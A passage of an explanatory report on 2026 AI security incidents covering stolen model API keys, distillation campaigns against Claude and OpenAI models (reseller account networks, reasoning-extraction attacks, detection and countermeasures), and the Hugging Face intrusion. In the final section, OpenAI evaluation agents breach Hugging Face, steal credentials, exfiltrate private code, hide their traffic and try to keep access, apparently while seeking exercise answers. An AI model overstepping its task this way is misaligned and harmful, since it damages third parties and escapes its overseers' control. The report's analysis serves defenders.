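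Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen copy works. If the ShinyHunters key had expired after a day, the thieves would have needed to steal a new one about 20 times to continue for three weeks. Stealing replacements is harder for thieves who have lost access to the place where they found the first key, but METR's attacker had set up lasting access to the researcher's server and could probably have collected each new key. Anthropic describes malware that keeps sending new logins from an infected computer after the victim has reset the old ones. Replacing credentials, as Hugging Face did after its intrusion, works only once the attacker is out of the system.

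Truffle Security's search showed that scanning public code and apps finds working keys. Scanning is cheap, and key owners should do it before criminals do. But it would not have found METR's key, which an agent gave away, and it probably would not have found the ShinyHunters key, which the thieves took from a supplier during a break-in.

Unit 42 also recommends restricting keys to a company's own network, which would make a leaked key nearly useless to a transfer station. This may be the best option for a company whose software runs on a few known servers. It is less practical for staff who travel, and it would not stop an intruder who sends requests from inside the network.

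Finally, the operator can cut off access automatically. Okta reports that some AI companies now detect stolen accounts, log the users out and remove their payment cards, but it gives no figures for how often this works or how often it locks out honest customers. Cancelling a key by mistake could shut down a business's product. A temporary spending limit, with an urgent message to the owner, would do less damage.

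### Who pays?

When attackers steal access to a model, the account's owner usually pays for what they use. Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of recovering the charges, which can bankrupt a small business. A team of Mexican developers asked Google for relief from an $82,000 Gemini bill after an API key breach, but by early March 2026 Google had not adjusted it, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). METR avoided such a loss because its credits had cost it nothing.

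Contracts do not always settle the question clearly. Microsoft's standard agreement requires customers to control their users' access and makes them "responsible for any use of the Products that does not comply" with it, but a thief may not count as one of the customer's users. In its lawsuit, Microsoft said the defendants had fraudulently obtained the stolen services from Microsoft itself. Responsibility is even less clear in the ShinyHunters case, because a supplier lost its customer's key.

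There is a reasonable case for holding owners responsible, since they decide where to keep their keys and refunding every claim would encourage carelessness and false claims. But operators decide whether a key can have a spending cap and whether it has one by default. Unit 42 notes that many leave use unlimited to avoid interrupting customers' work. An operator could instead give every new key a low cap and require a fresh login to raise it. Some customers would reach the cap at a bad moment, but a three-person company would be much less likely to receive an $82,000 bill.

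## How are large campaigns to copy a model detected and resisted?

Some customers of proxy resellers are AI companies that want to copy the model they are paying to use. Copying a model takes a very large number of answers, so a company spreads its requests over thousands of accounts and can continue after losing many of them. The operator has to recognise that the accounts are connected, then find a response that still works after the company buys new ones.

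### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer sends a set of tasks, such as programming problems, to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves its answers. The developer then trains a second model, the student, on the pairs of tasks and answers. The training adjusts the student's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each successive token of the teacher's answer. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new tasks in a similar way to the teacher.

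The teacher model can also score the student's work. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of the student's attempts at a task, and a strong model can provide one using a rubric.

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is often the most valuable material for copying it, because the answer to a hard problem doesn't include the method. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), OpenAI found that, on coding and defensive security tasks, student models trained on a teacher model's exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries of it. This gives operators a reason to hide the full reasoning.

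Much distillation is uncontroversial. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI offers customers tools for distilling its models and that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3.

Anthropic objects to covert copying partly because it lets a competitor acquire abilities quickly and cheaply. It also argues that the copy lacks the original model's safeguards. This is plausible, since some safeguards are classifiers that run alongside the model, and collecting the model's answers doesn't copy them. Anthropic also reports, without giving figures, that in its own research distilled models gained dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either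 subject.

### Collecting the answers

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese laboratory that wants Claude's answers usually goes through a reseller. Resellers open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and also use stolen API keys. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing requests meant to copy Claude with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic calls such networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it bans. The networks also send some of their traffic through cloud companies that offer Claude, so each company has only part of the evidence.

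The laboratory's software sends the tasks, stores the answers and cleans them for training. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, also used Claude to clean the answers, write tasks and score training data.

According to Anthropic, other laboratories took the tasks from their own customers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed customers the answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. It kept at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek relayed requests from selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations and replayed them through Claude later, rather than using Claude to serve the customers. Most of this copying began just as a free trial of one Xiaomi model was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to collect such conversations.

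The customers probably did not know that another company was receiving their data. An engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company shared what looked like Kimi internal code and working login credentials, all of which went to Anthropic. The conversations Xiaomi replayed contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people.

A laboratory can also buy conversations with a model that someone else has collected. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. The buyer needs no account, so account checks cannot detect the purchase. Anthropic may have learned of the purchases only because SenseTime also used Claude to write the software for its copying project.

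MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the service was meant to collect exchanges with those models. The suspicion is reasonable, but a company might also run such a service for the income.

### The disclosures of February 2026

In its first report, published on 23 February, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. The three companies together used about 24,000 accounts.

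The number of exchanges is a poor guide to what a laboratory gained. DeepSeek ran by far the smallest campaign, but it had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and those grades could be used directly in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

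Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. To keep up with a customer that switches this quickly, an operator needs detection that works on a new model from the day it launches.

Watching MiniMax's campaign taught Anthropic how a laboratory goes from collecting data to launching a model. But the laboratory keeps getting answers while the operator watches. Anthropic does not say how long it waited before cutting MiniMax off.

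Google and OpenAI complained of the same problem that month. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reported that one campaign had sent over 100,000 requests to Gemini. This is less than 1% of the MiniMax figure. Google may have faced less copying, stopped it sooner, or counted requests differently.

In a memo to the US Congress, quoted by Computer Weekly, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. It told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, Just Security reported.

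### Seven laboratories by September

In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories and gave figures for five of them:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

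The total is about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February figure, and Alibaba accounts for about four fifths of it. Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and used the results to train three versions of its Qwen model. Alibaba also used Claude to build software for training and to research new model designs.

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators on 10 June. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June in that letter. If both counts are right, the letter did not include at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges. Either most of the copying happened after 5 June, or Anthropic later connected more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.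 The first is quite possible, because it would require an average of about 2.2 million exchanges a day over the remaining eight weeks, and Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million.

The totals do not measure how much training data each laboratory obtained. Most of Zhipu's exchanges were for cleaning outputs it had already collected, and Moonshot may not have kept everything it relayed. An exchange can also range from a short answer to a long piece of code.

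OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an effort, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The attackers did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into stored conversations. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reported 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. OpenAI's number is much smaller than Anthropic's 23 million for Moonshot, but it covers only this type of request.

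### Why limits on single accounts miss the pattern

On its busiest day, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges through more than 3,500 accounts. That averages roughly 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. This would be a lot for a person typing questions, but a developer who runs a coding agent all day could reach a similar number, because the agent sends a new request at each step.

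Other campaigns asked much less of each account:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 860 a day |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 26 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 a day |
| Moonshot's relayed requests, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 a day |
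| Campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 in total |

The daily averages are based on every account being active throughout the campaign. If the operator banned some accounts and the laboratory replaced them, the accounts active at any one time averaged more requests per day. Resold accounts may also have carried other customers' requests.

If Anthropic had limited every account to 500 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed at least 6,000 accounts on its busiest day, far fewer than the 20,000 that one reseller network ran. Moonshot would probably not have been affected, but some honest developers would have reached the limit every day. A limit like this makes copying a model slightly more expensive, but not enough to stop someone who wants to do it.

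### What gives a campaign away

Operators find the useful evidence by comparing accounts. Anthropic describes a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many businesses might write such a prompt, but Anthropic received tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Software can find such repetition by ignoring details that change, such as names and numbers, and grouping prompts by what remains.

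The subjects of the requests are another clue. A copying campaign concentrates on what the student model needs to learn, while a company's staff ask about all sorts of things. All three campaigns in the February account targeted Claude's most distinctive strengths, mainly coding, reasoning and tool use.

DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical, synchronised patterns. Anthropic thought this indicated load balancing, in which software divides one queue of work among many accounts. Load balancing lets the work continue when the operator blocks an account, but it also makes supposedly unrelated customers speed up and slow down together.

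Anthropic used metadata to identify the laboratories. Metadata is information about a request other than its content, such as the network address it came from. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users behave the same way on their own platforms.

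NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026), published in September, also advises operators to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large business. The second signal should help detect laboratories that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, a practice the three US agencies also describe.

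Honest customers can set off all of these alarms. A firm with 300 developers may pay with one card, connect from one address, use one prompt template and start work at the same time each day. A university group testing models on a standard set of problems will send thousands of similar prompts on a narrow subject. An operator can be more confident that it has found copying when it sees a combination of signs that honest use rarely produces, such as hundreds of accounts under unrelated names that share both a payment card and a template. Anthropic has not published a false positive rate for its copying detectors, so outsiders cannot tell how well they distinguish copying from honest use.

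### From banning accounts to finding the organisation

Alibaba first used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that made the traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Anthropic banned the whole pool, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that some laboratories use software that automatically switches to another route when an operator blocks the current one.

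Anthropic now tries to work out which organisation is behind suspicious accounts instead of banning them one at a time. Banning a single account alerts the organisation that Anthropic has noticed something, and does it little harm. Once Anthropic has mapped the whole network, it can ban all the accounts at once and use what it knows about the organisation to recognise the next set.

Mapping takes time, though. At Alibaba's peak rate, a week's delay would have given the company about 21 million more exchanges, more than Anthropic counted for all three laboratories in February. An operator could slow suspicious accounts while it investigates, but a sudden slowdown might warn the laboratory.

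Shared resellers make attribution harder. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and a reseller's pool may include individual developers who only wanted a lower price. An operator that attributes every request in a pool to one company will overstate that company's campaign. A mistake can also be expensive for the accused company. Alibaba's shares fell 4.8% in Hong Kong after the June accusation, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026).

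Identity checks make it harder for these campaigns to get new accounts. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. By September, it could require any user to prove their identity if their account showed signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it banned accounts whose users failed to do so. An honest customer has to pass such a check once, while a network of 20,000 accounts may need thousands of convincing identities. However, resellers already deal in false identities, so the checks are more likely to raise their costs than to put them out of business.

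Operators can also share what they know. Anthropic gives technical details of campaigns to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and the three agencies recommend that operators compare activity across their platforms. Competitors have to be careful about such cooperation, and Anthropic asked the US government in June to clarify how antitrust rules apply to it.

In an April memo, the presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models might not keep their abilities as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House planned to share information about campaigns with American AI companies and help them coordinate, ASIS International reported. Lawfare doubted the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. Those doubts look justified so far, since nearly all the exchanges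 that Anthropic counted in its September report took place after the memo.

### Making the answers less useful

An operator that cannot keep copiers out can still try to limit what they get. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which Anthropic expects will make stolen transcripts less useful as training data. Copying laboratories have responded by looking for ways to make models reveal the full reasoning. One sent over 12,000 requests to test which methods worked, then used the successful ones on a larger scale.

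Some of these methods depended on editing the earlier part of a conversation. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the system prompt, tools or messages that come before the model's reasoning. O'Shei describes a similar defence at OpenAI, whose system discards the reasoning that followed a message if someone edits that message. OpenAI also runs classifiers that look for leaked reasoning in the model's instructions to outside tools.

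In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The second figure may be too optimistic if the attacks in the test were older than the new defences, as happened when Gemini 2.5 was tested with an old set of attacks. But copying a model takes many successful extractions, and at a 0.2% success rate each one would take about 500 attempts on average, which makes this an expensive way to collect training data.

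O'Shei objects that customers also lose something when they see only a summary of the reasoning tokens they pay for. A developer who can read an agent's full reasoning may notice, before the agent deletes something important, that it has stopped following instructions. A summary may leave out the sentence that would have warned them. An operator could show full reasoning to customers whose identity it has verified, but laboratories would then have a reason to steal or rent those customers' accounts.

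The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a more aggressive measure, which is to alter answers subtly when the operator suspects copying. The copying laboratory might then unknowingly train its model on flawed data. The agencies also report that some laboratories check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures, so the alterations would have to be hard to spot. That is a problem for honest customers flagged by mistake, because they may blame their own work for the slightly worse answers instead of complaining, as they could about a ban. An operator should have much stronger evidence before altering answers than before requiring an identity check.

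### Zhipu changes its target

Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu wanted to improve the model's hacking skills. Its researchers turned public data on software flaws into practice challenges and tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards repeatedly hindered this, and according to Anthropic, Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. It switched to another American company's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says Zhipu chose these two models because it judged their safeguards to be weaker.

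Anthropic built those safeguards mainly to stop people from using Fable for attacks, but they also made that skill harder to copy. Fable passes flagged requests to a weaker model, so a copier would get weaker answers in the area it cares about most.

This was a success for Anthropic, but a smaller one for American AI companies as a group, because Zhipu still got its solutions elsewhere. An operator's defence also depends on its older models, because protecting the newest model helps less if an almost equally useful one remains available with fewer checks.

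Anthropic and US government agencies seem to differ on how well Claude Fable 5 was protected. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable to train its model Kimi K3. Anthropic's case study of Moonshot describes copying from its Opus models and does not mention Fable.

### How strong is the case against the laboratories?

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' accusations the day after they appeared. A spokesperson called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In July, China had also rejected a Trump administration claim that Moonshot built its main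 model with Anthropic's technology, insisting that China's AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

The accused companies have said less. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to reporters in June, and *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Internazionale, 2026) reported the same in September. Chen and Zhang's article relies instead on Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" that Chinese companies were climbing. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list three months later.

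The ministry is right that distillation is common, but this is a defence of the technique, not of how the laboratories are said to have used it. A company that distils its own model does not need false identities or stolen payment cards, and does not pass its customers' passwords to a competitor. The charge of a double standard is stronger when American companies call the copying theft. The Decoder mocked Google and OpenAI for complaining about data theft at all, presumably because AI companies have trained their models on other people's work without asking.

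A more serious difficulty is that outsiders cannot check the evidence. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions and lists the kinds of evidence it used, but it has not published the logs. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked part of the July campaign against it to Moonshot without offering hard evidence. Some of this secrecy is justified because the logs contain customers' data and publishing them would show the accused laboratories how the operators recognised them. An operator could let an independent auditor examine the logs in confidence, which would provide an outside check while avoiding most of the risks of publication.

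The government's advisory does not settle the matter, and it contains at least one mistake. It lists models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in early 2025. DeepSeek may have copied these models later for other purposes, but it could not have used them to train R1.

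Anthropic also has something to gain from these accusations. In its February account, it argued that the copying strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported and that holds back its competitors. In June it asked the government to penalise organisations that copy models, while senators were considering a blacklist. These interests give Anthropic a reason to publish its largest numbers and its most alarming cases, but they don't make the accusations false. A company that really had lost valuable work would probably ask for the same things. An analyst quoted by ASIS International said that belief in such accusations shapes US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

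Published Chinese research provides some support. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, reports that this research openly discusses imitating the reasoning of Western models. This shows interest in the method, but not that any of the seven companies used fake accounts.

Three competing companies have reported large-scale copying of American models through resellers, and the resellers advertise in public, so the copying has very likely been happening. The claims about which laboratories are responsible are plausible but rest mainly on the operators' word. The weakest claim is the U.S. agencies' statement that distillation is the "core" of the accused Chinese companies' development. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not measure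 how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. Measuring this would require comparing a laboratory's model with a version trained without the copied answers, which only the laboratory could build.

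## What did Hugging Face learn from the intrusion of July 2026?

Hugging Face and OpenAI both published long technical reports on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Outsiders therefore know much more about it than about laboratories that copy AI companies' models, where they can check very little of what the companies say. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation, and they were apparently looking for the answers to the evaluation's exercises. Hugging Face did not know this while it was fighting the intrusion.

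### How a dataset let the agents in

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets. Anyone with an account can upload a dataset, which the company's software then opens automatically, for example to show visitors the first few rows. Some datasets include settings or code that control how a program loads them. Hugging Face therefore constantly has to process files from strangers on machines connected to the rest of its systems.

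Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this kind of processing is where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". "Uniquely" may be too strong, because services that convert documents or process images run a similar risk. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* makes this point and recommends isolating all of them.

The agents used malicious datasets to make a processing machine return some of its own files, which contained secret keys and the source code of the processing software. They also used malicious datasets to make the machine run their commands. Hugging Face had a filter that limited where datasets could load data from, but ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) explains that the filter only blocked requests to outside addresses. It didn't stop these attacks because both used what was already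 on the machine.

Leaked credentials also helped the agents. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could upload material, and shared the credentials with other agents.

### From Thursday to Monday

The fullest account from the defender's side is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline that appeared on 27 July. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

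| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base on an outside machine |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data, trying to keep access and removing traces |

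The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. On Saturday they averaged more than five actions a minute. Most of their actions over the whole period failed, but they could try another approach straight away.

At 19:53 on Saturday, the agents gained full control of one machine. By 22:43 they had a credential that gave them administrator access to several clusters, groups of machines that a company manages as a unit. Hugging Face had mistakenly given these rights to a shared account. noze argues that this configuration error helped the agents more at that moment than all the previously unknown software flaws they had used.

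The agents sent commands and collected results through ordinary public websites and public datasets on Hugging Face itself, instead of setting up their own server. Security software that blocks addresses with a bad reputation would not have stopped this traffic, and it would probably also have allowed traffic to the Microsoft services that carried data out in EchoLeak.

Criminals with the agents' access could have done much more damage by deleting data or holding it to ransom. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said that every time the agents issued a destructive cloud command, they used an option that only simulates it (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

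### What the agents reached

In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets and apps, and had verified that its published software was clean. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

A later timeline revealed more about the internal damage. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents accessed an internal database, production clusters and a small set of source code repositories, and that they gained permission to change those repositories. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on credential and key stores, but the agents still read one stored object containing 136 keys.

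Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and it found no access to other customer content. The agents also read technical records of searches. In a version of the timeline quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face described the datasets as holding solutions to the evaluation's exercises. It later softened this to say only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the exercises, in the version quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

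Hugging Face made other corrections. It distinguished the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the shorter time the agents spent inside its systems. It also clarified that the agents had not breached Modal, the cloud company whose servers hosted their outside base. The agents had instead taken over a program that a Modal customer had left open to the internet. Dubach considers such corrections a strength as long as a company dates them and explains what changed. Forlini, however, described the Modal correction as a quiet update.

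OpenAI added in its August report that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's processing machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken credentials for the company's internal network and staff messaging platform. They had also copied some private data to public pages on Hugging Face, including an archive that they encrypted and split into five parts. On 13 July they changed a private code repository and proposed merging the change, which triggered an automatic process that ran their code. Nobody merged or released the change.

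The reassuring findings therefore support only narrow conclusions. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches in its code. Dubach's version, that no unauthorised change shipped to users, fits OpenAI's account better. Hugging Face also found no sign of bulk copying from its internal database, but private code still left the company.

OpenAI and Hugging Face had different reasons to play down what happened, but their accounts agree on the main events. This agreement makes the story more credible than either account alone would be, although the accounts are not fully independent because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline.

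### An alert that did not wake anyone

A company the size of Hugging Face has many programs watching for suspicious activity, and most of what they flag is harmless. Hugging Face uses a language model to search these alerts for real signs of an attack, and the system then looks for connections between those signs.

A single alert may mean little. A processing machine may request cloud credentials as part of its normal work, but an innocent explanation is much less likely if the machine has also loaded a strange dataset and begun contacting a file-sharing site. Hugging Face says it discovered the intrusion by correlating signals like these. Vectra AI, a security company, called this method the part of the case that other defenders could most easily copy.

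But the detection did not lead to a fast response. According to ZenML, an AI security agent connected the signals but underestimated how serious they were, so the system never alerted the staff on call. Kaspersky gives a similar account, but noze says the system failed to connect the signals during the attack. Hugging Face's own statement supports ZenML's version. ZenML, Kaspersky and noze all agree that the system rated the danger too low.

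Kaspersky adds that Hugging Face's defences blocked many attempts of the same kind over several days without anyone investigating. Security systems often record a blocked attack as needing no action because the defence worked. But the agents kept trying until something succeeded, and the growing number of blocked attempts was a warning. Kaspersky's dates are not fully reliable, because it says the agents were inside from 9 July, two days before they got in.

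Hugging Face says that the intruder spread through its clusters "over a weekend", and that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. Fewer people may have been watching on Saturday and Sunday, which would help explain why the agents kept their access until Monday afternoon, more than 39 hours after they gained administrator rights. Kaspersky draws a lesson from the timing and advises companies to practise responding at night and at weekends. But if the alert system rated the danger too low, it might not have paged anyone on a weekday either, and the main difference may be that somebody looks at the less urgent alerts on weekdays.

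Even with the new alerts, a responder would have had to work quickly, because the agents went from full control of one machine to administrator access across several clusters in 2 hours and 50 minutes. Someone paged at the start of that period could probably have disconnected the machine in time if they had the authority to do so without consulting others.

### Reading 17,000 events

To remove an intruder, a company has to know which credentials the intruder has taken, because any it misses may let the intruder back in. Hugging Face gave its log of more than 17,000 events to analysis agents, which were language models with access to tools. The agents worked out the order of events and listed the credentials the intruder had touched. They also separated real damage from decoys and collected traces, such as addresses and file names, that could reveal the same intruder elsewhere.

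Hugging Face says this reconstruction took hours, when such work would usually take days. That is the company's estimate, since nobody did the same work by hand to compare. The detailed timeline came two weeks after the intrusion ended, so the initial reconstruction was only a first pass.

The search for stolen secrets is better evidence of how much the models helped. The attackers had split up, scrambled and compressed the data they took, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. With help from a language model, investigators worked out the encoding and found its key in the logs, which let them recover about four times as many. A company that replaced only the credentials found by the simple search would have left three quarters of the stolen ones working.

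Hugging Face was also lucky to retrieve some of the attackers' logs, while stopping the intrusion, from the outside machine they had used as a base. Investigators matched these logs against the company's records. If the attackers had taken more care to destroy logs, the company would have had a much less complete picture of what happened.

The evidence helped identify the attacker. On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the incident had affected its data. On 20 July, while investigating an alert on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and it contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its response, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The two companies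 realised they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

### When safeguards block the defender

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. It had to send them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". According to noze, the safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

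An investigator might paste in malicious code and ask what it does, but so might a criminal who wants to reuse it. Claiming to be a security professional doesn't prove good intent, since the spies who used Claude in 2025 made the same claim. The safety margin in Fable's classifiers was also likely to catch a lot of incident response work.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines. The model came from Zhipu, one of the companies Anthropic later accused of copying Claude. ZenML says Hugging Face used a compressed version, which needs less computing power.

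Running the model itself also let Hugging Face keep the working credentials in the attack data inside the company. Even a fully cooperative commercial model would have required Hugging Face to send sensitive material to another company during the break-in. Anthropic, for example, was storing all traffic to Fable for 30 days at the time.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test in advance a capable model that they can run themselves. This is easier for a company that already has powerful servers. One reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a small organisation could manage with a much smaller model. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four "sparks", apparently meaning Nvidia's desktop AI computers. Nobody in the exchange had tested either option on an attack like this one.

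In its disclosure, Hugging Face complained that usage policies had bound the defenders but not the attacker. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The imbalance was real, but this attacker was unusual because OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers and reduced the models' refusals to measure their full ability. An ordinary criminal would have to jailbreak a commercial model or use an open-weight one, perhaps the one Hugging Face used for its defence.

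On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which helps approved defenders use its models for security work. It encouraged other defenders to apply. This was a useful reply, although the refusals had come from Anthropic's models.

Approved access would solve part of the problem. An operator can check once that a customer is a real security team, then apply looser rules to that team's requests. But the team has to apply before an attack, since it can't wait for approval while an intruder is spreading through its network. Its data would still go to the operator, and its account would become more attractive to thieves. For work involving live credentials, a model on the defender's own machines is still safer, even if it is somewhat less capable.

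### What Hugging Face changed

By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the routes that the malicious datasets had used and rebuilt the machines it knew were compromised. It later rebuilt its core clusters from scratch as a precaution. ZenML gives a fuller list of repairs, and most of them correspond to a particular step in the intrusion:

| What the agents used | What Hugging Face changed |
|---|---|
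| Dataset settings that could run as code | Its software no longer evaluates them as code |
| A cloud service that gave credentials to a compromised program | It blocked access to this service for all programs in its clusters |
| One administrator credential shared across clusters | Each cluster now has its own |
| Stolen credentials that worked from outside machines | It replaced them and now flags credentials used from unexpected places |
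| Alerts that never reached the staff on call | A serious alert now pages someone within minutes |

Hugging Face also tightened its admission controls, the rules for which programs a cluster can start. It replaced credentials even for clusters that the agents had not directly accessed, which was sensible because the first search had missed many stolen secrets. It told users to replace their access tokens as a precaution and reported the incident to law enforcement.

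The first repair in the table stops the method the agents used to run commands, but software that reads many kinds of files will probably have other flaws. The next three repairs are likely to be more useful in the long run, because they limit what an intruder can do after exploiting a flaw that is still unknown. Kaspersky would go further and run all such processing in a sealed environment with almost no network access. That would have made the agents' initial access far less useful, though it takes more work to maintain on a platform whose users keep introducing new file formats.

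Hugging Face says that a capable human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, and that the agents differed mainly in scale. They tried thousands of approaches, and the few that worked were hard to spot among the failures. In Hugging Face's view, such attacks make ordinary weaknesses "more expensive for defenders". A company might once have left a mistake until next year because an attacker would need days of patient work to find it, but such mistakes now need fixing sooner.

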